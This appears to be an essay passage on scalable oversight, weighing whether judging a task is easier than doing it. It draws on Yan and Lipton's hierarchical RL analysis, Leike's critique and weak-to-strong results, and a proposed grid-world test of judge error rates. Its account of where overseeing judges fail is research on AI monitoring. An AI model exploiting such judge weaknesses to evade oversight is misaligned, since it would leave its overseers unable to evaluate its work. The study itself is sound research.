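*A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) analyses a case where people can judge only pieces of output below a certain size. When people give numerical scores, the paper's algorithm can learn from feedback on these small pieces alone. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than the number of attempts, so the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. When people compare pieces instead of scoring them, the algorithm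 needs feedback on both the small pieces and the choice of sub-goals.

Comparing paths piece by piece is not enough to find the best one overall. For example, a maze might have two routes to the cheese, one through a kitchen and the other through a garden. A judge that compares paths only within each room can find the best path in each, but can't tell whether the best kitchen path is better than the best garden path, because those comparisons determine only differences in reward within a room. Someone also has to compare the two routes as wholes, if only in outline.

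Comparing outlines can require the planning knowledge that the judge was not supposed to need. In Montezuma's Revenge, going to the locked door was easy to recognise, but it was the wrong sub-goal until the agent had the key. Dividing up a task also helps only if the task is hard to judge because of its length, and even a single line of a proof can be too difficult for the judge to check.

### What each side can answer, and how to test it

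People who rely on judging being easier than doing can reply to Stechly and colleagues that GPT-4 is weak by current standards, and that better instructions made self-checking work on the same kind of puzzle. They can also argue that training only requires a judge to favour good attempts over bad ones, as GPT-4 did in the Game of 24.

Sceptics can reply that Bohnet and colleagues succeeded on tasks with known rules, where a program can check the results perfectly. Alignment research has no such rules, and Leike's own evidence on harder judgements is mixed. At OpenAI, Leike and colleagues trained a model to point out bugs in code. It missed fewer bugs than before, but people who used its criticisms were not significantly better at telling correct programs from faulty ones. In another experiment, they trained large models on a smaller model's labels. The large models were not much better than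 the small one at predicting which answers people prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that ordinary human feedback will not scale.

A grid-world experiment could test the two positions by using one model as both player and judge and changing one source of difficulty at a time. Longer routes would make the game harder to play but no harder to judge, since the judge only has to see whether the mouse reached the cheese. To test the judge's need for knowledge, the experimenter could secretly swap the left and right buttons and give the judge only the map and a list of button presses. The agent could learn the new controls through practice, but the judge would misread the list. Covering part of the board would test the effect of a limited view.

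In each version, the experimenter would measure how well the model plays with the same tools it has as a judge, then train an agent on the model's verdicts. Throughout training, a program would recalculate the judge's error rates, a and b, on the agent's latest attempts. A second agent would learn from correct verdicts with random errors added at those rates. Both agents would train on a similar number of errors, so if the first did worse, the cause would be which attempts the judge got wrong.

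If judging is easier than doing in the way oversight requires, the agent should become much better at the game than the judge, and *a* should stay well above *b* as the agent improves. If the sceptics are right, *a* and *b* should converge once the agent overtakes the judge, even when the judge knows the rules and sees the whole board. If they converge only when the buttons are swapped or part of the board is hidden, the judge's problem is missing information, and giving it the rules or a better view would help more than replacing it with a stronger model.
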